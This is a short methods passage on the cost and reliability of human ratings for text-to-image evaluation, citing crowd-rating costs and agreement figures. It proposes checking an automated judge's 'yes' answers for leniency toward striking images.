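Rating scales are the cheapest way to get human judgments of single images. Otani and colleagues paid raters five cents to score one image for both realism and prompt match. They collected 15,000 ratings of 5,000 images in 30 hours for about $750, before any platform fees. These ratings were least reliable on the prompts that models are most likely to get wrong. Agreement on prompt match was 0.48 for everyday captions but only 0.19 for DrawBench, a set of deliberately difficult prompts.

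At the same hourly pay of about $10, having people fill out a checklist would cost about 25 cents per image per rater, or $3,750 for 5,000 images with three raters each. Hard prompts cost more because they produce more questions. Otani and colleagues also found that a stable ranking of models needs more than 500 images per model, so using fewer prompts to save money is risky.

Using an automated judge avoids most of this effort, and people can spend their time checking the answers most likely to be wrong. In Ban and colleagues' test, roughly one in 15 of the better judges' "yes" answers was a mistake. Rechecking a sample of "yes" answers, with extra images from the generators that produce the most striking ones, would show whether beauty makes the judge more lenient.
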